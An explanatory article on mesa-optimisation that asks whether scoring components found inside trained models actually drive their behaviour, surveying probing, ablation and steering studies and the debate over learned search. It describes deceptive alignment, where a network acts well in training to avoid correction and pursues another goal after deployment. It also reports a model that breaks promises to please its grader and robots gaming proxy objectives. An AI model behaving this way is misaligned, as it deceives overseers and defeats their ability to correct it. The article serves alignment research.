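# Mesa-optimisers: whether an evaluator inside a trained model drives what the model does

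## What an internal evaluator is, and three questions to ask about it

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself optimises, searching among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The term comes from AI safety research, where the worry is that training might produce such a model unintentionally, with an objective that might differ from the one its developers had in mind. Such an objective is one kind of internal evaluator, a component of a model that scores things. Researchers have recently found several candidate evaluators in language models, but for most of them it is not yet fully settled whether the component determines what the model does.

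### Training and reward

Developers design a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, then run a training process that nudges these numbers until the network does well by some measure. They do not write the rules by which the network chooses its outputs. For example, a network learning to get through mazes receives a picture of the maze at each step and outputs a probability for each possible move. This mapping from what the network observes to what it does is its policy. A very simple policy would be "turn left whenever there is a wall ahead". At the end of each attempt, the training program computes a number called the reward, say 1 if the network reached the exit and 0 if it didn't.

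In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the program then changes the parameters, for each move of the attempt, by this rule:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters, R for the reward, α for a small step size, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses move a in situation s. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the move just made more probable. Moves that came before a reward therefore become more common. If an attempt earns no reward, this version of the rule leaves the parameters unchanged.

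R appears in that formula only as a multiplier on a change to the parameters. It is not an input to π, so the network doesn't receive it while choosing a move. (Some designs do feed past rewards to the network as an extra observation, but the method doesn't require it.) If someone deleted the reward code after training, the network would go through mazes exactly as before. The training program uses reward to change the model, and a model can earn plenty of reward without representing it or aiming at it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) allow in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that language models can also reliably earn high reward without representing the concept at all. But a language model may already represent reward before any reward-based training begins, because the text it first trains on includes a great deal about reinforcement learning.

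The word "reward" is part of the trouble. In 2026 slides on what reward could correspond to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx separates the demand that reward supply the signal for updating from the demand that it be what the agent tries to achieve. The formula above guarantees only that reward meets the first demand.

A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. A program for noughts and crosses might keep a table with one number per position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there, and usually pick the move that leads to the highest number. After such a move, it shifts the earlier position's estimate a little towards the later one's, V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)], so that results at the end of the game gradually change the estimates for the opening. A position halfway through the game may have a value of 0.9 but bring no reward. The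 table is a score inside the system, and the program uses it to choose moves. A neural network could learn something like this table without anyone building it in, and then it would be much less obvious what the numbers were connected to.

### Mesa-optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied most of the vocabulary for learned optimisers. They count a system as an optimiser if it searches through a space of options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual training process, is an optimiser because it searches among parameter settings. They call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion it selects by, such as reaching the maze's exit, the base objective. If the resulting maze network works by laying out several routes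 internally and taking the best, it is a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*). Its mesa-objective is whatever makes one route count as best, such as shortness.

A system can produce good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does no searching. The objective an observer can infer from what a system does is called its behavioural objective. Everything has one, even a bottle cap, which perfectly meets the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

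The mesa-objective matters when it differs from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, in a training set where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then produce the same behaviour and the same reward. If the agent is later placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors, go just as competently to the red objects, or do neither competently. Nobody can tell from the training record which it will do. Someone who could find the objective inside the network, and be sure that the network acted on it, would know in advance.

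The second condition is easy to overlook because a mesa-optimiser meets it by definition. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a whole network that runs an optimisation process, not for a subagent inside it, and they define the mesa-objective as the criterion by which that process selects outputs. A scoring component that a researcher finds in a network may not determine which outputs the network selects, and the arguments that training tends to produce optimisers are not enough to identify which component, if any, does.

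### What counts as an internal evaluator

An internal evaluator is any component of a trained model whose activity ranks or scores outcomes, plans or situations. The component may be one neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in the model's activity. (At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers. A direction is a particular weighted sum of these numbers, which is high for some texts and low for others.) The definition excludes the reward, which the training program computes outside the model, and the behavioural objective, which an outside observer attributes to the model.

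The clearest example of an internal evaluator is a planner's objective. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a small tree search into its computation. They suggest that a flexible enough network could learn a similar algorithm.

An estimate of the chance of success is also an evaluator, though it doesn't measure which goals are worth having. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. They gave the model conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", with only +1 or −1 as feedback on each try. They took a paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule, and subtracted the model's average activity on the words before the dash from its average activity on the words after it. They averaged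 this difference over many conversations to get a direction in the model's activity, which carries over to mathematics problems. Activity along this direction is higher where the model expresses confidence in its answer, and drops just before the model writes "Wait" and changes its approach. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1% of the neurons in a layer are enough to predict with moderate accuracy whether the model's answer will be right, before it starts writing that answer.

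How likely a plan is to work is a separate question from how welcome its result would be. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) define an "evaluative representation" as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, whereas representing it as cold is descriptive. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, and found a direction in its activity that predicts which tasks it prefers.

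Finally, a model may represent how somebody else would grade its work. This kind of evaluator is knowledge about how the work would be scored, and it may or may not influence what the model does. A student, for example, can know that an examiner rewards long essays and still think this is a silly way to mark. Anthropic noted in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model reasons about being graded at significant rates, and not always in words.

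### Reading, driving and endorsing

For any internal evaluator, we can ask whether an observer can read its score from the model, whether the score drives what the model does, and whether the model endorses the score.

Human cases show that the answers can differ. A chess commentator scores every move aloud but makes none, and the game would go the same way without her. A smoker who has resolved to quit and then lights a cigarette acts on a craving he rejects. A person can also sincerely believe, on reflection, that an evening run is the best plan and still stay on the sofa, in which case they endorse the score but it doesn't drive what they do.

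Researchers usually read a score with a probe. They record the model's activity on many inputs for which they already know the quantity of interest, train a small predictor to estimate that quantity from the activity, and test it on new inputs. Success shows that the activity contains the information, but reveals little about what the model does with it. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech, and the network's later layers may never use what the probe reads.

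*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model counterpart to the chess commentator. The researchers asked three open-weight models about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a linear classifier on the models' internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one the classifier ranked highest, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the models' default answers. But the evaluator may not have been in the model at all, since the researchers built the classifier and it may have combined information that the model itself never combines.

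An evaluator drives behaviour to the extent that changing its scores, with the rest held fixed, changes what the model does in the direction of the new scores. To test this, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off part of the model's activity (ablation) or adding a chosen direction to it (steering). In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the activity of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke that activity down into thousands of separate features. Removing features that had large weights in the probe and also strongly influenced the model's True or False answer flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number that had large weights only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%, although removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading the most. A single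 accurate probe therefore mixed features that drove the answer with features that mostly did not. A probe for "good plan" could be just as mixed, though truth is not quite a score of outcomes or plans.

The definition includes the clause about direction because showing that neurons matter to a model does not show that the model follows their score. When Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of their success-predicting neurons in single early layers, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The neurons evidently matter, but losing them may simply have broken the model. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary.

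The answer also depends on which behaviour is being asked about. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. By varying the sign and strength, they moved the probability that Gemma chose the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Jiang and colleagues could make Qwen persist or backtrack by steering along their direction, but raising it on one option in the user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. Although both directions might be called "value", the first drives choice between tasks and the second drives how firmly the model sticks to what it is already doing.

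Driving comes in degrees, too, and can grow during training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an OpenAI o3 model on invented documents about what its grader rewards. The copies came from a training run without safety training, and the task forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the work. A late version from the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. (The intervention changed the model's beliefs without locating any component that holds them, so it shows that a model of the grader drives behaviour and leaves open where in the network it sits.)

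Endorsement is the hardest to pin down. A model endorses a score if its wider judgements and dispositions favour acting on that score. These may show in what it says when asked, what it chooses elsewhere, or whether it corrects itself, and the signs need not agree. In some of its transcripts, the late o3 version acknowledged the conflict and broke the promise anyway. That resembles the smoker, but the transcripts would look the same if following the grader had become the model's settled policy and the acknowledgement were just talk. Endorsement may also vary with the character a model plays. Gilg and colleagues' direction rates harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma plays its usual assistant, but the order reverses when a prompt has it play an evil character, so any question about whether "the model" endorses a score has to specify the character.

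### What a discovered scorer might be

Suppose a probe finds a number inside a coding assistant that tracks how highly an automatic grader would rate each draft of a program. A high rating could be the assistant's mesa-objective. The assistant would then write whatever the grader rates highly, including code that passes weak tests and does nothing else, and developers could use the number to predict this. The number could instead be one influence among many, weighed against the user's instructions and the assistant's habits, so that turning it down would change behaviour only a little. Or it could just be information about how the grader works, which the assistant uses to warn the user that the tests are weak. The probe could be equally accurate in all three cases. Developers might train away useful information if they mistook the third case for the first, and they would leave a misaligned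 objective in place if they made the opposite mistake.

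## How mesa-optimisation arguments connect an internal score to behaviour

By definition, a mesa-objective steers behaviour, but a scorer that a researcher finds inside a coding assistant may not. Hubinger and colleagues' conclusions about mesa-optimisers apply to the assistant only if it uses the scorer as the definition requires.

### What the definition settles

Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs. Two programs might take identical routes through every maze in a test, one by laying out routes and comparing their lengths, the other by following a memorised rule at each junction. Only the program that compares routes has a mesa-objective. An observer would infer the same behavioural objective for both, since Hubinger and colleagues define this as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. (Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards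 from an agent's actions to a reward function that would explain them.)

Hubinger defended the focus on internals in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Behaviour during training can't distinguish a network that has an objective from a bundle of heuristics that gets the same results, and the two may act very differently in new situations. Estimating how likely gradient descent is to produce an optimiser also requires some idea of what one looks like inside. Hubinger illustrated the difference between behaviour and internals with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It clearly acted as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it ran on many heuristics and not much search. In that case, winning would be its behavioural objective, but it would have no coherent mesa-objective.

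A mesa-optimiser is the whole network. Earlier writers used the term "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it came out of discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. The older term suggests a creature inside the network, perhaps working against it, which is a separate theory with its own assumptions. If the mesa-optimiser is the whole network, there is no need to explain how its objective determines what the rest of the model does, as there would be if the scorer were just one component among many.

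On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which gives longer paths higher scores. The program passes it to a routine called "my_maximizer", which actually minimises, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of "my_utility", and that a tool which revealed the variable names but not the implementation would badly mislead its user. Similarly, a probe could read "my_utility" perfectly for every path, but anyone who took the reading for the program's goal would predict the opposite of what the program does.

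### From a score to behaviour in new situations

Suppose someone has found a scorer in a model and wants to predict what the model will do in situations unlike its training data. Written out in full, the inference goes like this:

1. The model contains a component whose activity scores options. (This needs evidence, and a probe can provide some.)
2. Before acting, the model compares several options by these scores. (The definition of a mesa-optimiser assumes this. For any particular network it needs evidence.)
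3. The model picks an option because it scores high. (The definition assumes this too. Showing it in a particular network takes an intervention.)
4. What the model picks in this way determines the behaviour in question, and habits or other processes don't override it. (The definition assumes this for a network that is a mesa-optimiser through and through. In a mixed system it needs evidence.)
5. In new situations, the component still scores options by the same criterion. (The definition does not guarantee this, so it needs evidence.)
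6. In new situations, the model still predicts well enough what its options would lead to. (This needs evidence as well.)
7. So in new situations, the model's behaviour tends to bring about whatever the component scores highly.

Calling a network a mesa-optimiser already assumes that it compares options, picks those that score highest and acts on its choice. Hubinger and colleagues then argue that once training is over, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective. Because the network computes its behaviour from its mesa-objective, they expect it to pursue that objective more robustly than the base objective in unfamiliar situations. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they are assuming search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.

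The criterion itself may shift, as Gilg and colleagues' preference direction did when a prompt had Gemma play an evil character.

The model's predictions can also fail while the criterion stays the same. Suppose a game-playing agent plans by tree search, using a model of the game that it learned in training. In levels unlike any it has met, the learned model may predict nonsense. The agent would still choose the plan with the highest expected score, but the plan would not lead where the model predicts, and someone who knew the agent's objective perfectly would still get its behaviour wrong. One of the paper's authors accepted a case of this kind in an online exchange with a critic, but argued that looking inside is still worthwhile. If we know that a system decides by evaluating X, we can expect failures where that evaluation doesn't connect to the rest of the system as it should. We can't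 anticipate these failures from a description such as "it acts as if it wanted X", because it leaves out what made the system act that way in training. This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it also means that we have to check separately whether the evaluation is connected to the rest of the system.

It is harder to say how much of a system's behaviour must come from search for the system to count as a mesa-optimiser. Filan pointed out that people jump at loud noises and go to appointments because they are in the calendar, without comparing plans. Hubinger replied that comparing options for every muscle movement would take far too much computation, but that people sometimes use search to choose strategies and revise their habits. He counted humans as mesa-optimisers, though not as a central example.

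In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, an online debate about the definition, one contributor compares three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape in every free moment. Carol never plans to escape, but would walk out if she found an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, there is a 99.999% chance that Carol will stay inside, whereas Alice or Bob will sooner or later arrange for all five layers to fail together. Bob resembles Carol as a person, but to the prison's architect he is nearly as dangerous as Alice. Similarly, a scorer that controls a small part of what a model does may not help predict its ordinary behaviour, but may still be what matters for safety.

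### How training can leave the wrong score in place

None of this yet implies that the score differs from what the developers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives in a pair of formulas, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser plans perfectly:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training searches for the parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores highest on the base objective O_base. The network with those parameters selects its policy using its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa affects the training score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data get the same score.

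For example, suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns the lamp on, and that training rewards light. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. The training data do indicate that the reward is for light, because it arrives only when the lamp comes on, but training selects networks by their behaviour, and these two behave the same way.

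Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly beyond them. The agent that goes to red objects because every door in training was red is pseudo-aligned. They distinguish several ways in which this can come about, mostly with cleaning robots:

- In proxy alignment, the network optimises something that went along with the base objective in training. One robot values the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, and given the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep again. Another values dust in its vacuum cleaner, and will empty a potted plant to get more.
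- In approximate alignment, the network has something close to the base objective but can't represent it exactly.
- In suboptimality alignment, a mistake makes a bad objective produce good behaviour. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist might clean a room well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed.

Of these examples, the robot with the mistaken belief is the most instructive for anyone hoping to infer goals from scores. Its score always drives its behaviour, but if it learns what really happens to dirt, it will stop cleaning even though the score itself has not changed.

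In deceptive alignment, too, the behaviour looks right for a reason that may not last. In Hubinger's example on AXRP, a network's objective is to reach green arrows, but it infers that training selects for reaching the end of the maze. It therefore goes to the end during training, so that training won't modify its objective, and heads for the arrows after deployment, when nobody will correct it. Its internal score would drive every move in training, but the moves would look like those of a network whose objective was to reach the end.

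### Why training might favour search

All this matters in practice only if training produces mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues offered two main hypotheses for why it might.

One concerns variety. Noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few simple rules play it perfectly. Suppose instead that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself in each situation, and the rest on tuning the network's responses directly. The tuning has to be shared among all N situations, whereas the network can put its own x bits into whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

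(P − f(x))/N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest. To see what happens, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best choice is 5 bits of search, against almost 1,000 bits from tuning. With 100 situations it is 50 bits of search and 75 from tuning, and with 200 the entire budget goes into building the searcher. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that a searcher costs about the same to build however varied the environment is. They also note that x has a ceiling, because the finished network has only so much computation to work with.

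The other reason is that training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can compress a very complex policy into a very short description. A general method for solving any maze takes much less space to write down than every turn of a long one. A training process with a strong bias towards short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it only ever used one maze.

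Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might not produce a network that searches. Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, and part of a search algorithm may be no more useful than none, so training may never reach the complete algorithm. A penalty on running time should also discourage search, because rules of thumb worked out once, during training, take less time to run than a new search on every input.

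Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) turned this last consideration into a general objection. The compression argument measures simplicity by the length of a program, not by how long it takes to run. By that standard, shuffling a list at random until it happens to be in order is an excellent way to sort it. Human programmers tend to write short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, but a neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example was 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Whatever the network uses to compare options is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov expected gradient descent to find something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics, with exceptions such as randomised mazes, where there are few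 regularities to exploit and search needs few extra resources.

John Wentworth replied within days, in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), that critics had too crude a picture of search. Someone planning a trip to the shops notices that time is the tightest constraint, finds a gap in the calendar, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing a thousand possible trips and scoring each one. Ignoring most of the constraints at first works on many kinds of problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a useful guide to which way to try. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind, as when a route from Los Angeles to Seattle starts with a route to Sacramento. A network with one search procedure that accepts any goal could reuse it for every subproblem, and Wentworth expected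 the preference for compact solutions to favour such a procedure.

In the comments, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for producing heuristics was a strong argument for expecting efficient search inside networks, and moved substantially towards that view. To Vendrov, the point about subproblems seemed to apply only to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, and not to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Vendrov still rejected Wentworth's compression argument, which was that a policy needing fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more networks implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov objected that if this were so, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Another commenter, Lucius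 Bushnaq, thought that having half the parameters free was already a lot, and the two did not settle the point.

Neither side's conclusion would establish that a network contains the scorer that the numbered inference starts from. Vendrov uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates many candidates, which would have to contain something that scores them. Wentworth's general-purpose search takes in a goal and returns a plan, and may score very few whole plans on the way. Wentworth treats evaluating consequences mainly as a test that an observer can apply to the finished plan. A network could search in this sense without a component that gives each option a number. *Searching for Search*, a later forum post, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is" once we look beyond the textbook examples.

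The compute objection is much weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning than for one pass through its network. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares models that write out their search through a maze, including the cost of each step, with models that produce only the solution. The solution-only models can do the work internally on small mazes, but they fall behind as mazes grow. This fits Vendrov's view of what a network can do within a fixed compute budget. A model that can write thousands of words before answering has a much larger budget and can use its own text as memory. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that being able to store intermediate results would favour mesa-optimisation.

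Some researchers have built optimisers into networks on purpose. *MesaNet* (2025) describes language models of up to a billion parameters with a layer that solves a small optimisation problem as it reads, finding the linear model that best fits the sequence so far. Training determines what the layer optimises. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) had proposed that ordinary transformers learn to do something similar on their own. These objectives meet the definition of a mesa-objective, but they only measure fit to the text. They don't give the network a preference about anything outside it, so these systems are poor evidence for the kind of mesa-objective that worries safety researchers.

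Recent restatements of the compression argument differ in how much of the original caution they keep. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning as three pressures that make mesa-optimisation "likely" in capable systems. It also introduces mesa-optimisers as pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goal, although the original definition includes those whose objectives match it. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) is closer to the 2019 wording. It says that searching for a good answer can have advantages over memorising one for each situation, and that nothing guarantees that the mesa-optimiser's objective will match the training objective.

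### Control, and bad generalisation without search

Networks might pursue the wrong thing even if they never search. In *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper, Abram Demski argued that people use "optimiser" for two kinds of process. Selection tries out options, scores them and keeps the best, and the rejected options have no consequences beyond the effort of evaluating them. Control gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path and corrects its course as signals come in, and each correction affects what it can do next. A chess program does both, because it has one game to play well and chooses its moves by scoring many possible ones.

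The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser covers only selection. Demski's missile might track its target and steer by a formula, without ever comparing one course with another. Under that definition it has no mesa-objective, although it contains a representation of its target and will fly somewhere else if someone changes that representation. Demski added that such controllers might survive attempts to prevent mesa-optimisation. If developers suppressed search by limiting the computation available for it, they still wouldn't prevent a network from steering without search.

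One of the 2019 paper's authors welcomed the distinction in the comments and explained why the paper had concentrated on selection. The co-author argued that a selector keeps choosing whatever its own objective ranks highly, however unfamiliar the input, "because that's how selectors work", while a controller seems more likely to just stop working. This is the most direct support any of the co-authors gave for the step from a score to behaviour in new situations, but the one who gave it had "fairly low confidence" in it. A system might behave coherently across a very wide range of inputs without selecting anything. The co-author still suspected that complicated tasks call for search, and would have been surprised if a rocket could use fixed formulas to choose its own target and evade countermeasures. But OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, did well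 in fairly complex games without any search built into their design.

A system also doesn't need a sophisticated controller to generalise badly. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* discusses an agent in a game with chests and keys that appears to be trying to collect as many keys as possible. The agent could be a small network that follows a simple rule, moving towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall. In a setting where keys are worthless, it would still collect them competently. It would have the wrong behavioural objective and no mesa-objective. Some participants wanted to stop talking about optimisers and use the term "malign generalization", where a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not.

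In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, a co-author of the 2019 paper partly agreed, and separated two claims that the paper had run together. The first, "Optimisers", is that the agents in question are well described as searching for high scores. The co-author was happy to give this up. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that a trained system's goals, however they are best described, are in general distinct from the reward. The co-author regarded this as the main point and wanted to keep it. Giving up the first claim makes the worry more robust, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to find the goal by looking inside the network. As another participant pointed out, a method for extracting a network's objective will not help much if the network has no explicit objective.

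Researchers now apply the vocabulary of 2019 both to systems that search and to systems that don't have to. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) applies the split between inner and outer alignment to classifiers, using an "as-if" objective that it derives analytically, so the classifier need not search. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in agents that kept their abilities in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a different route to a bad goal from mesa-optimisation, but the two overlap more than that suggests. A pseudo-aligned agent that goes to red objects instead of blue doors is a case of goal misgeneralisation whether or not it searches. Search would add the ability to plan, so the system could conceal its goal, a possibility *The Veto Variable* also stresses.

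### Whether the two objectives can be compared

"Mesa≠Base" assumes that the mesa-objective and the base objective can be compared. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* doubted that they always can be. A selector optimises quantities in its own model of the world, whereas a controller such as a thermostat acts on the world directly and may have no model. A training process that works like a controller can produce a selector, and vice versa. If only one of the two has a world-model, it is hard to say which quantities in that model correspond to anything in the other.

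In the maze with the red doors, the training program computes reward from the true state of the maze by checking whether the agent is at a door. A mesa-objective would apply to the network's internal representation of the maze, which may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to a door. The two formulas given earlier avoid this problem by assumption, since they define O_base and O_mesa as functions that both assign a value to a policy.

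An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Hubinger and colleagues describe, gives a partial answer. It computed a learned reward and the true reward for the same sequences of play and plotted one against the other. If one rises steadily with the other, the two are aligned over those sequences, even if they are computed from quite different things. Researchers could use the same method on a mesa-objective if they can read it out as a score for each sequence. The key-collecting agent has no such score, so they can only compare its behaviour with the reward.

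## The ways a score can be connected to action

The effect of a score inside a network depends on how the rest of the network uses it. Suppose a courier robot can reach its customer by route A, B or C, and a component inside it scores the routes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Without any influence from these scores, the robot habitually takes A with probability 0.05, B with probability 0.80 and C with probability 0.15. Engineers could connect the component to the robot's choices in several ways, and a probe would read the same three scores in each case.

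### One robot, five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, nothing consults the score. The robot follows its habit and takes A on 5% of trips, whatever the component computes.

The score could instead reweight the habit. The robot multiplies each habitual probability by exp(b · score), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(route) = habit(route) · exp(b · score(route)) / Z

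The number b sets how much the score counts. With b = 2, the three products are 0.05 × e^1.8 ≈ 0.302, 0.80 × e^1.2 ≈ 2.656 and 0.15 × e^0.4 ≈ 0.224, which add up to about 3.182. Dividing each product by this total gives probabilities of 9.5% for A, 83.5% for B and 7.0% for C. B's probability rises slightly even though A has the higher score, because C's falls by more than A's rises. With b = 10, the robot takes A on 55.6% of trips.

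In a best-of-four arrangement, the habit makes four independent suggestions, possibly with repeats, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. It takes A if A comes up at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. It takes C only if all four suggestions are C, which happens about once in 2,000 trips.

A robot that scores every route and takes the best one always takes route A. Developers could train a new policy to imitate this robot. The imitator also always takes route A. It may still contain the scoring component, but it has learned to go straight from the address to the route without using it.

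We then swap the scores of A and C, so that A has 0.2 and C has 0.9, and change nothing else. The table gives the percentage of trips on each route.

| Arrangement | Original scores (A / B / C) | After the swap (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| Habit only | 5 / 80 / 15 | 5 / 80 / 15 |
| Reweighting, b = 2 | 9.5 / 83.5 / 7.0 | 2.1 / 73.0 / 24.9 |
| Reweighting, b = 10 | 55.6 / 44.3 / 0.2 | 0.02 / 21.0 / 79.0 |
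| Best of four | 18.5 / 81.4 / 0.05 | under 0.001 / 52.2 / 47.8 |
| Full search | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Imitation of the search | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

Before the swap, nobody could tell the searching robot from its imitator by watching deliveries and reading scores, because in both the component ranks A first and the robot always takes A. After the swap, the searching robot takes C and the imitator still takes A. The swap also makes the robot with b = 2 take C more than three times as often, even though it had been taking the second-best route on most trips and so appeared to ignore its score. Whether behaviour agrees with a score is therefore weak evidence of whether the score drives the behaviour.

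### Driving by degrees

The swap raises the use of C by 18 percentage points with b = 2, by 79 with b = 10, by 48 with best-of-four and by 100 with full search. These figures measure how strongly the score drives the choice, but only for this change of scores. If an experimenter instead raises only A's score, from 0.9 to 0.95, the robot's use of A rises from 56% to 67% with b = 10. The robot with full search already took A every time, so its behaviour doesn't change, even though its score determines every choice. Search and best-of-four respond only to the order of the scores, whereas reweighting responds to the gaps between them. Adding the same amount to all three scores changes nothing in any of the arrangements. If steering a score has no effect, the experimenter may have changed it too little, or changed every option's score by the same amount.

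The reweighting rule is less arbitrary than it looks. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive it as the best compromise between scoring well and staying close to an existing policy. The quantity to maximise is

E_π[score] − τ · KL(π ‖ habit)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy π departs from the habit, and τ, called the temperature, sets the price of departing. For any policy at all, this quantity equals τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the reweighted habit with b = 1/τ. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique best choice. When b is 0 the robot just follows its habit. As b grows, its choices approach those of full search, provided that the habit gives the best route some probability.

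Engineers have built this arrangement into language models. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) starts with a model trained to imitate text, which supplies the habit. It then trains two estimates. Q is how well things will go after each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and V is how well they are going already. When the system writes, it adds β(Q − V) to each token's logit, the raw number the model turns into a probability. Adding to a logit multiplies the probability, so this is the courier's rule with β in place of b.

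The weight of a score can also change from one decision to the next. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, has a policy network that suggests moves and a search that estimates how good they are. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* shows that AlphaZero divides its search among moves in a way that approximates a compromise between favouring high estimates and staying close to the network's suggestions.

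*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that the weight AlphaZero gives to its network's suggested moves is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of simulated games, so four times as much search about halves it. The same evaluator therefore drives AlphaZero's move more strongly after a longer search.

### What gets proposed

Under best-of-four, the robot takes its top-scoring route, A, on fewer than one trip in five, because the habit seldom suggests it. The robot would need 14 suggestions per trip to take A more often than not. If the habit never suggested A, the robot would never take it, however high its score. Reweighting wouldn't help either, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by any weight.

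Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of this limit when they used their classifier to pick from a language model's sampled answers. Accuracy would have improved by a further 40% if the model had produced the right answer in every case where the classifier would have ranked it first.

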